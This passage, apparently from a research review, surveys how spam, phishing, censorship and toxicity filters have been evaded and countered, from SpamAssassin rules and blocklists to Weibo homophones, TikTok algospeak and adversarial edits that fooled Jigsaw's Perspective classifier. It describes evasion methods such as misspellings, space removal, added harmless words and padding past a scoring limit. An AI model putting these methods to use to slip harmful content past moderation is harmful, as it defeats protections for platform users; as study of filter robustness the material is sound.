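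Guerra and colleagues could test the explanation better because they knew when each rule came out. In 2010, they ran the content rules from six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected since 1998. The rules introduced in each release matched less and less spam after the release date, except those in the newest, which spammers had little time to react to. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007.

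The table shows how common some of the tricks were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

| What the rule detects | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook-style message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name contains an IP address (2007 rule) | 2% | 9% |

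The declines fit Pu and Webb's explanation but do not prove it. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak will probably become less common whether or not anyone detects it. Use of the HTML tricks also began to fall at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against them appeared in June 2004. Other filters may have started the decline, or spammers may have abandoned the tricks for another reason.

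Guerra and colleagues list ten persistent rules, five of which test the name a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. These five may have persisted because spammers increasingly sent mail through infected home computers, whose names often contain their network addresses. Changing how thousands of hijacked machines identify themselves takes more work than retyping a subject line in lower case. Guerra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

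Many spammers do not seem to have adapted. About 41 percent of the messages belonged to a group that most releases, old and new, caught easily. Guerra and colleagues suspected that these messages used words like "Viagra" without disguise. They concluded that a filter faces many spammers at different stages of adaptation, and that dropping old rules could let old spam back in.

### Learned normalization in Gmail

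Google later built tolerance for misspellings into the part of a neural network that turns words into numbers. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that takes up to 16 characters of a word and represents each as 24 bits. It accepts any Unicode character, so it needs no fixed vocabulary. A small network then turns these 384 bits into 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, most of them with random typos, so that variants of a word would get similar numbers. A filter that uses the encoder can therefore treat "m@dam" much like "madam" without a table of lookalikes.

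To test this, they used three programs that repeatedly try character changes, looking for ones that make a classifier fail. On 1,000 news articles, the attacks succeeded 44.8 percent of the time against a transformer with RETVec, compared with 71.3 percent against the same type of network with SentencePiece, a common way of splitting text into pieces.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent and cut wrong rejections by 19.4 percent. Bursztein and colleagues explain more clearly that their own 38 percent is a share of the spam the earlier model had missed. With wrong rejections held at 0.80 percent of legitimate mail, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The earlier model must therefore have missed about 1.3 percent of spam and the new one about 0.8 percent, so Gmail had been missing less spam than Google's wording suggests.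 At Gmail's scale this is a substantial gain, though Bursztein and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of messages.

RETVec still works from character codes, one word at a time. If a spammer puts spaces between the letters of a word, the encoder receives single letters. It receives nothing from text in a picture.

### Spam written by language models

A spammer who uses a language model to reword the offer has less need for disguised spellings. The model can also write a different version for every recipient, which makes fingerprinting less effective. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) show how easy this is by using language models to produce 23,100 variants of real emails for testing filters.

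Most of the recent evidence concerns phishing, in which an email imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested text normalization on phishing emails from ChatGPT and Llama. The models' safety training interfered with writing them, and only 88 of about 300 emails were convincing enough to use. Logistic regression detected 67 percent of these 88 in one set-up and 73 percent in another.

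*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) had more success with a small neural network trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail. On 333 model-written emails aimed at particular people, it reached an F1 score of 91 percent. (F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged messages that are phishing.) The training data contained no model-written examples, so these emails must still have had something in common with older phishing. The paper also cites a field study in which model-written phishing worked as well as human-written phishing, and nearly 10 percent of recipients gave away their login details.

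Researchers generated the emails in these detection tests, and real attackers may write better ones after seeing what gets through. Bad spelling is no longer a reliable sign of phishing, but attackers still have to direct the victim somewhere. Toth and colleagues therefore test detectors both on the subject and body alone and with the links, sender and attachments included.

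## Anti-spam measures aimed at senders and payments

A spammer who rewords an email still has to send it from some computer, link to some website and, if the email sells something, collect the money through some bank. Operators can check these as well as the text. Some of SpamAssassin's most persistent rules already tested the name of the sending computer. Measures against senders and payments have generally held up better than word-based checks, although spammers have found ways around all of them.

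### Blocklists and sender reputation

Every computer that connects to a mail server has an IP address, a number that identifies it on the internet. The computer can't easily fake this number, because the server sends its replies to that address. A blocklist is a shared list of addresses that have recently sent spam. A mail server can check each incoming connection against the list and refuse those from listed addresses before it receives any text. Large providers also keep a sender reputation, a record of what an address or domain has sent and how recipients reacted.

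*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how quickly one blocklist listed infected computers. The researchers had infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control through malware). For about two weeks, they checked the blocklist every half hour. It contained 4 to 6 million addresses that had sent mail to spam traps. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Of those listed later, half appeared within an hour and a half of receiving such orders. More than three quarters of the computers that never appeared had never reported a successful delivery.

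The effect of blocklisting on delivery depended on the recipient. Kanich and colleagues compared delivery rates at 10,879 domains before and after blocklisting, and most rates fell. They could not tell how much of the fall was due to the blocklist and how much to other filters that had learned to recognize the messages. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

Spammers responded by finding more addresses. Kanich and colleagues say blocklists drove the growth of large botnets, since an infected home computer usually starts with a clean record. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), add that spammers used webmail accounts and hijacked whole ranges of addresses, and that botnet operators rented out their machines. Infected computers cost about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia, so a new address cost between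 half a cent and 20 cents. Blocklist entries therefore go out of date quickly, as rules against misspellings do, but the spammer has to pay for each new address.

Some spammers tried to fill domain blocklists with useless entries. Levchenko and colleagues collected 13.6 million different domains from the spam of one botnet, Rustock, and nearly all were invented. They attribute this to such a campaign.

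Other spammers relied on the good reputation of legitimate sites and services. About a third of the links that Levchenko and colleagues followed redirected to another site. Some 40 percent of these redirects appeared to run through hacked websites, 9 percent through free hosting services and 6 percent through link shorteners. A filter that blocks such a link may also block legitimate mail that mentions the hacked site. Spammers can also buy accounts at reputable providers. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk, though the accounts were still for sale.

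### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A domain's reputation is of little use if anyone can send mail in its name. Email originally allowed this, because a sender could type any address in the "From" line. Three standards now help receivers detect forged addresses.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server is authorized to send mail for a domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of authorized servers in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The receiving server takes the domain from the message's return address, which readers do not normally see, and checks whether the connecting server is on that domain's list. A pass does not show that the return address matches the "From" line. SPF can also fail on legitimate forwarded mail, because the forwarding server is not on the list.

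With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in DNS. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature often survives forwarding, but the signing domain, too, can differ from the one in the "From" line.

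DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on what receivers should do with mail that fails, such as putting it in the spam folder or rejecting it, and can ask for reports.

Suppose a spammer owns the domain pills.example and wants to imitate a bank that owns bank.example. If the spammer sends and signs the mail as pills.example but writes the bank's address in the "From" line, SPF and DKIM pass and DMARC fails. All three pass if the spammer registers bank-help.example and uses it throughout, or sends the mail from a hijacked account at the bank. Authentication protects the bank's exact domain from forgery and gives the receiver a domain whose reputation it can check.

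The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published a revised version of DMARC on May 20, 2026 and moved it to its standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as an invented payments.bank.example. The abstract of the IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* describes the result of a DMARC check only as information receivers can use when deciding how to handle a message.

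### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75 percent. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, then announced stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep complaints below a limit. Some of the rules apply to senders of any size, according to the City of Montreal's advice to senders, *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*.

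According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must match the "From" line. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. For 5,000 messages that all reach inboxes, those limits are 5 and 15 complaints. A sender above 0.3 percent can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Rewording a message lowers the complaint rate only if it makes recipients less likely to complain.

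Google phased in enforcement. It began with temporary errors and in April 2024, under its original timetable, started rejecting some of the mail that broke the authentication rules. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections.

In October 2024, Kumaran reported that Gmail users were receiving 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages and that the total for 2024 was down by 265 billion, according to tech360.tv. The number of bulk senders that followed good security practice had risen by 50 percent. Valimail, which sells email authentication, adds in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains introduced authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of the year. These figures show that senders complied, but not how much spam the rules stopped, because the number of unauthenticated messages also falls when a spammer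 starts signing messages.

Kumaran said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If both figures count the same mail, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day still reached inboxes. Google can count only the spam that it or its users recognize, so the real number may be higher.

The rules can also be hard on small legitimate senders. Google permanently classifies anyone who reaches the 5,000-message threshold as a bulk sender. A charity that sends one large appeal therefore remains a bulk sender when it later writes to 300 supporters, and a single complaint gives it a complaint rate of 0.33 percent. Blocklists cause a similar problem for small organizations that share a mail server with strangers, because one customer's spam can get everybody's mail rejected.

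### How few messages lead to a sale

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm mainly to find out how many spam messages lead to a purchase. Storm's operators sent instructions to infected computers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in some of the spam to point to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button produced an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

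Over 26 days in 2008, the altered instructions applied to 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Recipients' mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. Spam filters then removed many more, and in the researchers' Gmail test accounts only about one message in 15,000 reached the inbox. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

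The revenue comes to $7.86 per million emails, but spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million for delivery, so Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated they had seen about 1.5 percent of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying these rates to other spam. With only 28 sales, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by a third or more in either direction, and some of the buyers' cards might not have worked.

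Even so, such low revenue per message helps explain why replacement costs matter. If a resource costs c dollars and works for N messages before someone blocks it, it adds c/N to the cost of each message. A $1 domain that lasts for a million messages adds $1 per million, which Storm's revenue could cover. If filters block the domain after 100,000 messages, it adds $10 per million, which exceeds Storm's entire revenue from those messages. A new spelling of "Viagra" costs almost nothing, so c/N stays close to zero even if filters learn the spelling within minutes.

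The same calculation applies to a spammer who tries to stay below Gmail's bulk threshold by using many domains. At 4,999 messages per domain and $1 each, the domains would cost about $200 per million messages if each lasted only a day. The spammer can reduce this by using each domain for longer, but that gives Gmail more time to collect complaints. (Whether cost-based checks have a counterpart in training is less clear, since a model does not buy domains.)

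### A few banks behind most of the sales

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the resource that spammers would find hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam. About 365 million of these led to shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They traced the shops to 45 affiliate programs, which run the shops, take the payments and arrange delivery. The spammers only advertise, typically for a commission of 30 to 50 percent.

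The researchers then tried to buy something from the main programs. The card network authorized 76 of the 120 attempts, and the transaction records identified the bank collecting the money for the seller. There were only 13 such banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. To calculate this percentage, the researchers assumed that all shops in a program used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

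Having few suppliers does not by itself make a resource a weak point for spammers. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains, but spammers could easily have switched to another registrar. The table compares the resources at the prices of the time.

| Resource | Cost of a replacement | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 in bulk | About 900 accredited registrars |
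| Web hosting | From $30 a month, or less for hacked computers | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked computers |
| Bank account for card payments | Setup fees, money held back by the bank, and a wait of at least five days and often weeks | Few banks willing to accept such sellers |

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. They proposed that American credit card issuers refuse certain payments to a list of banks known to serve these programs. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a seller could open a new account. The researchers expected considerable political obstacles.

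### What happened when accounts closed

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies, and brand owners began complaining about individual sellers. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product, the card network would identify the seller's bank, and the bank would have to act or risk a fine. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues combined about 170 of these complaints with their own test purchases from 25 drug programs and 15 software programs. They tried to place 676 orders over about two years and succeeded with 429.

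Nearly all the accounts that received complaints disappeared within 30 days. Sellers also stopped using accounts for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared accounts that had received complaints with those that had not. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same program.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
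|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

After a complaint, drug sellers usually had to change banks, but they were no more likely to stop taking payments altogether. Changing banks was still expensive. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who lost the account could lose this money. McCoy and colleagues say the loss was often more than $1 million. At Storm's revenue per email, a spammer would have to send about 127 billion emails to earn $1 million, roughly as many as all spammers together sent in a day in 2008.

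The software sellers did worse. In November 2011, one large software company started complaining about every program it could find and pursued each new account the programs opened. One program told its affiliates that it was closing until it found another bank, and a member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programs had closed. The table contains only 16 software accounts with complaints, so these statements from inside the business are important evidence. A Latvian bank that several of the programs used also got into serious trouble at about the same time, so the complaints were not the only cause. Some sellers had also learned to recognize test buyers and refuse their orders, which would make the programs look less active than they were.

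The surviving programs adapted in several ways. Two software programs removed the complaining company's products and kept selling everyone else's, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Drug programs replaced brand-name pills with generic versions. Others disguised their payments. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of the drug purchases carried the correct code for the type of business, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software program took payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

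Some of these defences also drove away customers. When one drug program began asking new buyers for photo identification, one affiliate complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero, and another said that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Programs that lost card payments tried Western Union, bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, with little success by 2012. Cryptocurrency has become much easier to buy since then, so programs may now have more success with it.

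*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment controls also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee. But these controls offer little protection against spam that sells nothing. Kanich and colleagues also followed a Storm campaign that offered a fake electronic postcard to infect more computers. About one in 265,000 of those emails led someone to run the program, some 47 times the rate of pharmacy sales, and the operators did not need a bank to benefit.

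## Banned words and toxicity scores on social platforms

Email providers can judge a message by who sent it or who collects the money. Social platforms can check accounts too, but they often want to remove the language itself, such as an insult, a threat or, on a censored network, a political term. The writer usually has nothing to sell and is trying to convey a meaning, which survives any rewording that readers can follow.

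Evaders on social platforms also have an advantage over spammers, because they talk to each other every day and can agree on a private code. A spammer writes to strangers, who can recognize "m@dam" but would not know such a code.

### Homophones on Weibo

Users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, sometimes wrote "river crab" to mean censorship. The Chinese for river crab, héxiè, sounds almost the same as héxié, "harmonize", which is slang for censoring. A censor who recognizes the substitution can ban "river crab" too. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, looked for replacements that would be harder to add to a blocklist.

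For each character in a banned word, their program finds other characters with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combines these into possible replacements, ranks them by how common their characters are, and picks one of the top 20 at random, so the replacement varies from post to post. In the researchers' sample of Weibo posts, 12,166 characters shared 419 sounds, or about 29 characters per sound, so a two-character word has roughly 29² = 841 possible spellings. Many of the replacements mean nothing, and the reader has to sound them out.

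To test the program, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored. They used 12 new accounts to post each one in its original form and in an altered form, and checked every minute for 48 hours whether the posts were still there.

| Outcome | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
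| Disappeared for another reason, such as closure of the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of posts removed individually | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Among the posts that Weibo removed, altered posts had lasted three times as long as originals, which gave more people time to read and forward them. But about the same share of both kinds had disappeared after 48 hours. The threefold difference is rough, because it compares 177 posts with only 31 and leaves out the many originals that vanished along with an account.

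More than half of the originals stayed up. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that censors paid less attention to new accounts without followers and to events no longer in the news. Weibo immediately refused only 7 of the originals and 10 of the altered versions. The researchers had to infer the banned words from censored posts because they had no copy of Weibo's list, so some words they replaced may not have been on it.

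They then paid 22 native speakers to read the altered posts, with three readers for each. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty. But readers could name all the original banned words in only 30 percent of readings, and at least half of them in 60 percent. Apparently they often got the point from the rest of the post. The readers knew from the instructions that some words were homophones, which would have helped, but they were reading about old events without the surrounding conversation, which would have made the posts harder to understand.

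A censor could respond by converting every post to sounds and searching for the sound of the banned word. This resembles the normalization that email filters use against disguised spellings, but it would block far more innocent posts, because people use the characters in these homophones all the time, while hardly anyone writes "m@dam" innocently. An average homophone appeared in 5,510 of 11.7 million ordinary posts. At 100 million posts a day, blocking it would wrongly reject about 47,000 posts daily. Blocking one such homophone for each of the 422 banned words in the study would hit nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of all Weibo posts, and blocking all 20 homophones for each word would hit more.

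The censor could instead have people check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, checking 47,000 posts for one word takes almost 16 hours. Checking all 422 words would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. Chinese platforms already employed large numbers of human censors, so the workload might not have stopped them, but it would have made each banned word much more expensive to enforce. To keep enforcement expensive, the program shortens banned phrases of four or more characters. Such long strings are rare, so a censor could otherwise ban all their homophones without affecting many other posts.

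### Variant hashtags on Instagram

Instagram stopped showing search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to misspelled versions of the hashtags, such as the one in the title. The misspellings became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15 to 30 percent higher in the communities that used the variants.

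Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that the posts with variant hashtags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders. This comparison can't establish the full headline's further claim that banning words makes the problem worse. People who took the trouble to learn the new hashtags were probably more committed to begin with, so the ban may have gathered them in one place without changing them. The ban clearly failed to close the community down, but its effect on anyone who lost interest when the old hashtag stopped working is harder to judge, because they would not appear among the users of the new ones.

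Some users later gave up hashtags and any other textual sign of what their posts were about, as Gerrard (2018) describes in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*. A blocklist has nothing to match in such a post, but strangers who search for the hashtag won't find it either, so the user loses some of the audience.

### Coded words on TikTok

TikTok users call this kind of coded vocabulary algospeak. "Seggs" stands for "sex", "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", and a picture of corn for "porn". In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 creators who used such words, most of them in the United States. Their videos covered subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and comedy. They used the codes mainly because they believed TikTok had restricted videos that broke none of its rules.

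The creators worked out by trial and error what TikTok seemed to check. Most thought it looked for keywords in captions, hashtags and text on the screen. Some therefore said a word aloud but changed its spelling in writing, while others whispered it or used a gesture. Creators also said that people in revealing clothes labelled their videos "fake body", hoping TikTok would not treat them as nudity, much as spammers added innocent words to get past email filters.

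The creators said that simple respellings such as "s3x" soon stopped working, and one sex educator thought TikTok had learned to detect "seggs" too. Entirely new words such as "unalive" seemed to work better. One creator estimated that algospeak worked about 90 percent of the time.

These are the creators' impressions. They could not see TikTok's rules, and nobody posted matching videos with and without the codes, as the Weibo study did. One creator who spoke openly about abortion was surprised that others thought they needed a code for it. But the researchers also found more direct evidence that TikTok comes to recognize codes. When they searched the app for 70 coded terms, three of them, including "sewer slide" for "suicide", returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline.

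Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often made it harder for them to make good videos.

### Small edits that lowered toxicity scores

A blocklist catches only the words someone has added to it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, tried to improve on blocklists with Perspective, a free service that estimates how "toxic" a comment is. Its developers defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They collected millions of online comments, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Perspective launched in February 2017, and news publishers including The New York Times adopted Jigsaw's technology for moderating comments.

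Within days of the launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) had found a way around Perspective, described in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine insulting phrases with toxicity scores of 79 to 91 percent from Perspective's demonstration site, and misspelled the insults or put dots or spaces between the letters. All nine scores fell to 20 percent or less. Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" in "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" lowered the score from 86 to 2 percent.

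Adding the word "not" to the original phrases usually turned an insult into a denial, but these versions still scored between 65 and 84 percent for toxicity. Perspective gave "It's not stupid and wrong" 83 percent and the misspelled insult "It's stuipd and wrong" 17 percent. Although Perspective was a learned model rather than a word list, on these phrases it responded to familiar spellings of insulting words and took little account of whether the sentence negated them.

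An edit that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on it in others, so an evader could build a dictionary of safe spellings. Not every misspelling worked, though. Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34 percent and had some resistance to random changes. Hosseini and colleagues chose their edits by trying different ones on a site that showed the score immediately. They suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments failed several times, which would limit this trial and error just as hiding delivery results limits a spammer's.

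The following year, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the same edits on the same phrases. The average score after editing had risen from 14 percent in 2017 to 72 percent, so Jigsaw had evidently updated the model to handle these edits. But the model was still vulnerable to an edit its developers had not yet seen. Gröndahl and colleagues deleted all the spaces in each phrase and added the word "love" at the end. The score for "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" fell from 97 percent to 37, and all nine phrases scored below 40 percent, the level under which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic.

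### Word-level and character-level models

Gröndahl and colleagues ran larger tests on seven combinations of model and training data from earlier research on hate speech. Five of these models split text into words. The other two used sequences of up to five characters, so a change to one letter affected only the sequences that contained it. The table shows F1 scores for detecting hateful posts for one model of each type. The columns marked "retrained" show the scores after the researchers added altered posts to the training data.

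| Change to the hateful posts | Characters | Characters, retrained | Words | Words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Two letters swapped in a word | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| A space inside each word | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
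| 10 to 50 words from harmless posts added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing the spaces turned a whole post into one long word that was absent from the word-level model's training data. Retraining did not help, because the next post became a different long word. Character-level models could avoid the problem if all spaces were deleted from the text, both in training and in use. An evader's changes to the spacing then had no effect, and F1 on unaltered posts fell by no more than 0.03.

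At least one of the changes reduced every word-level model's performance to almost nothing, and none did this to a character-level model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the character-level models classified Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while the word-level models classified tweets, which averaged 20. Adding 30 words to a tweet dilutes it far more than adding them to a Wikipedia comment. The training data also mattered a great deal. One word-level model was hardly affected by added words, because most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive too, so it had not learned to treat ordinary words as a sign that a tweet was not hateful.

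Adding harmless words to hateful posts worked about as well against character-based models as against word-based ones. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the way the models classified posts. A hateful remark makes a post hateful however much harmless text surrounds it, but the models classified each post by which kind of material was more common.

A plain blocklist does not have this weakness, because it flags any post that contains a banned word, whatever other text is added. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore suggest reconsidering keyword methods that detect only signs of hate. But such methods miss a good deal, as did the spam filter that ignored innocent words, and earlier studies found that word lists alone did worse than learned models.

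### The end of Perspective

Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and offers users no help in moving to another service.

The closure also affects researchers, many of whom used Perspective to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, and criticizes Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Such updates helped against misspellings, but they also meant that scores from different years could not be compared.

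Hartmann and colleagues also mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Anyone who knew this could have put 501 harmless characters in front of an insult, and even an accurate model would have missed it.

Later versions of Perspective still had trouble with meaning. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a set of test sentences after a major update and found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language. Other researchers found that Perspective detected hate speech poorly on real platforms, but better than the academic models they compared it with.

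Possible successors to Perspective include guard models, which are language models that check text against a written policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are two that anyone can download. An operator can put a definition of hate speech in the prompt and, in principle, explain that "unalive" means "kill". The model can also use the rest of the sentence, so it may be able to tell whether "corn" means the food or porn. Hartmann and colleagues consider guard models an improvement on Perspective, but point out that the result now depends on whoever writes the policy. They compared the tools' designs and did not test how well the tools detect anything, including coded words. A guard model may already recognize codes that were common in its training text. For newer codes, it has to rely on the context or on the operator updating the policy.

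### Codes that the audience can understand

A code is useful only if its intended readers understand it, which limits how much evaders can disguise their words. Two of the three Weibo posts that most readers found confusing were nearly two years old, and homophones had replaced every important word in them. Readers who no longer remembered the events had no other clues to the meaning.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which publishes in 32 languages, has a similar problem on TikTok. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the team disguises sensitive words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids substitutes such as "corn" because they may be specific to one language, culture or group. A filter can undo symbols and numbers more easily than it can recognize a new word, so Deutsche Welle is accepting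 a weaker disguise that more people can read.

A small group can choose a stronger code because its members can explain it to each other. If the code spreads, moderators can learn it the same way other newcomers do. For example, users have to be able to search for a variant hashtag, so Instagram employees can search for it too. TikTok creators noticed that codes stopped working as they became popular outside the community that had invented them. Evaders therefore usually can't keep a code secret for long while using it to reach a large audience.

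Moderators cannot always solve the problem by learning the code words. "Seggs" has no other meaning, so a platform can ban it without removing many unrelated posts. "Corn", used for "porn", and "accountant", which some TikTok users write for "sex worker", are ordinary words, and a platform that bans them will mostly remove unrelated posts, such as recipes and tax advice. The homophones on Weibo are even harder to block because they change with every post, and readers can work them out from how Mandarin sounds. Even so, censors who read the altered posts could evidently understand them too, and removed 177 within 48 hours.

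### Wrong rejections

The best-known blocklist error, the Scunthorpe problem, is named after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from opening accounts because its filter looked for banned strings anywhere in a word. Matching only whole words prevents this error, but it lets evaders get a banned word through by joining it to the next one.

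Even a filter that matches whole words may flag a post that uses a banned word harmlessly. TikTok removed an educational video about sexual assault for harassment after one of the TikTok creators wrote the word "harassment" in it. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), also says that TikTok sometimes deletes or hides posts that merely refer to contentious subjects. Such mistakes lead more people to evade the filter. A sex educator who would have written "sex" starts writing "seggs", and the platform has to decide whether to ban that word as well.

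Learned scores make similar mistakes for a different reason. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces the problem to the training data. Most of the comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity, even though the individual labels were mostly correct.

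Suppose a tenth of all training comments are toxic, but 60 percent of comments containing "gay" are. The odds of toxicity are then 1 to 9 overall and 6 to 4 for comments with the word. In a weighted word score like those of the early spam filters, the word multiplies the odds by 1.5 / (1/9) = 13.5. A friendly comment with no other informative words is scored as 60 percent likely to be toxic because it mentions that someone is gay.

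Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Jigsaw's Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, LGBTQ+ content and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. It also missed much of the hatred directed at marginalized groups, especially when the meaning depended on background knowledge. It did badly in some other languages too. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who had rated the comments or exactly how, so outsiders could measure these differences but not find their cause.

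Some of these errors also affected language models. Developers at Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data, and the filter probably removed a disproportionate amount of text in the dialects it over-flagged. Researchers then used Perspective to measure the resulting models' toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this measurement could not show what the filter had wrongly removed, because both had the same errors.

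### Blocklists as a first layer

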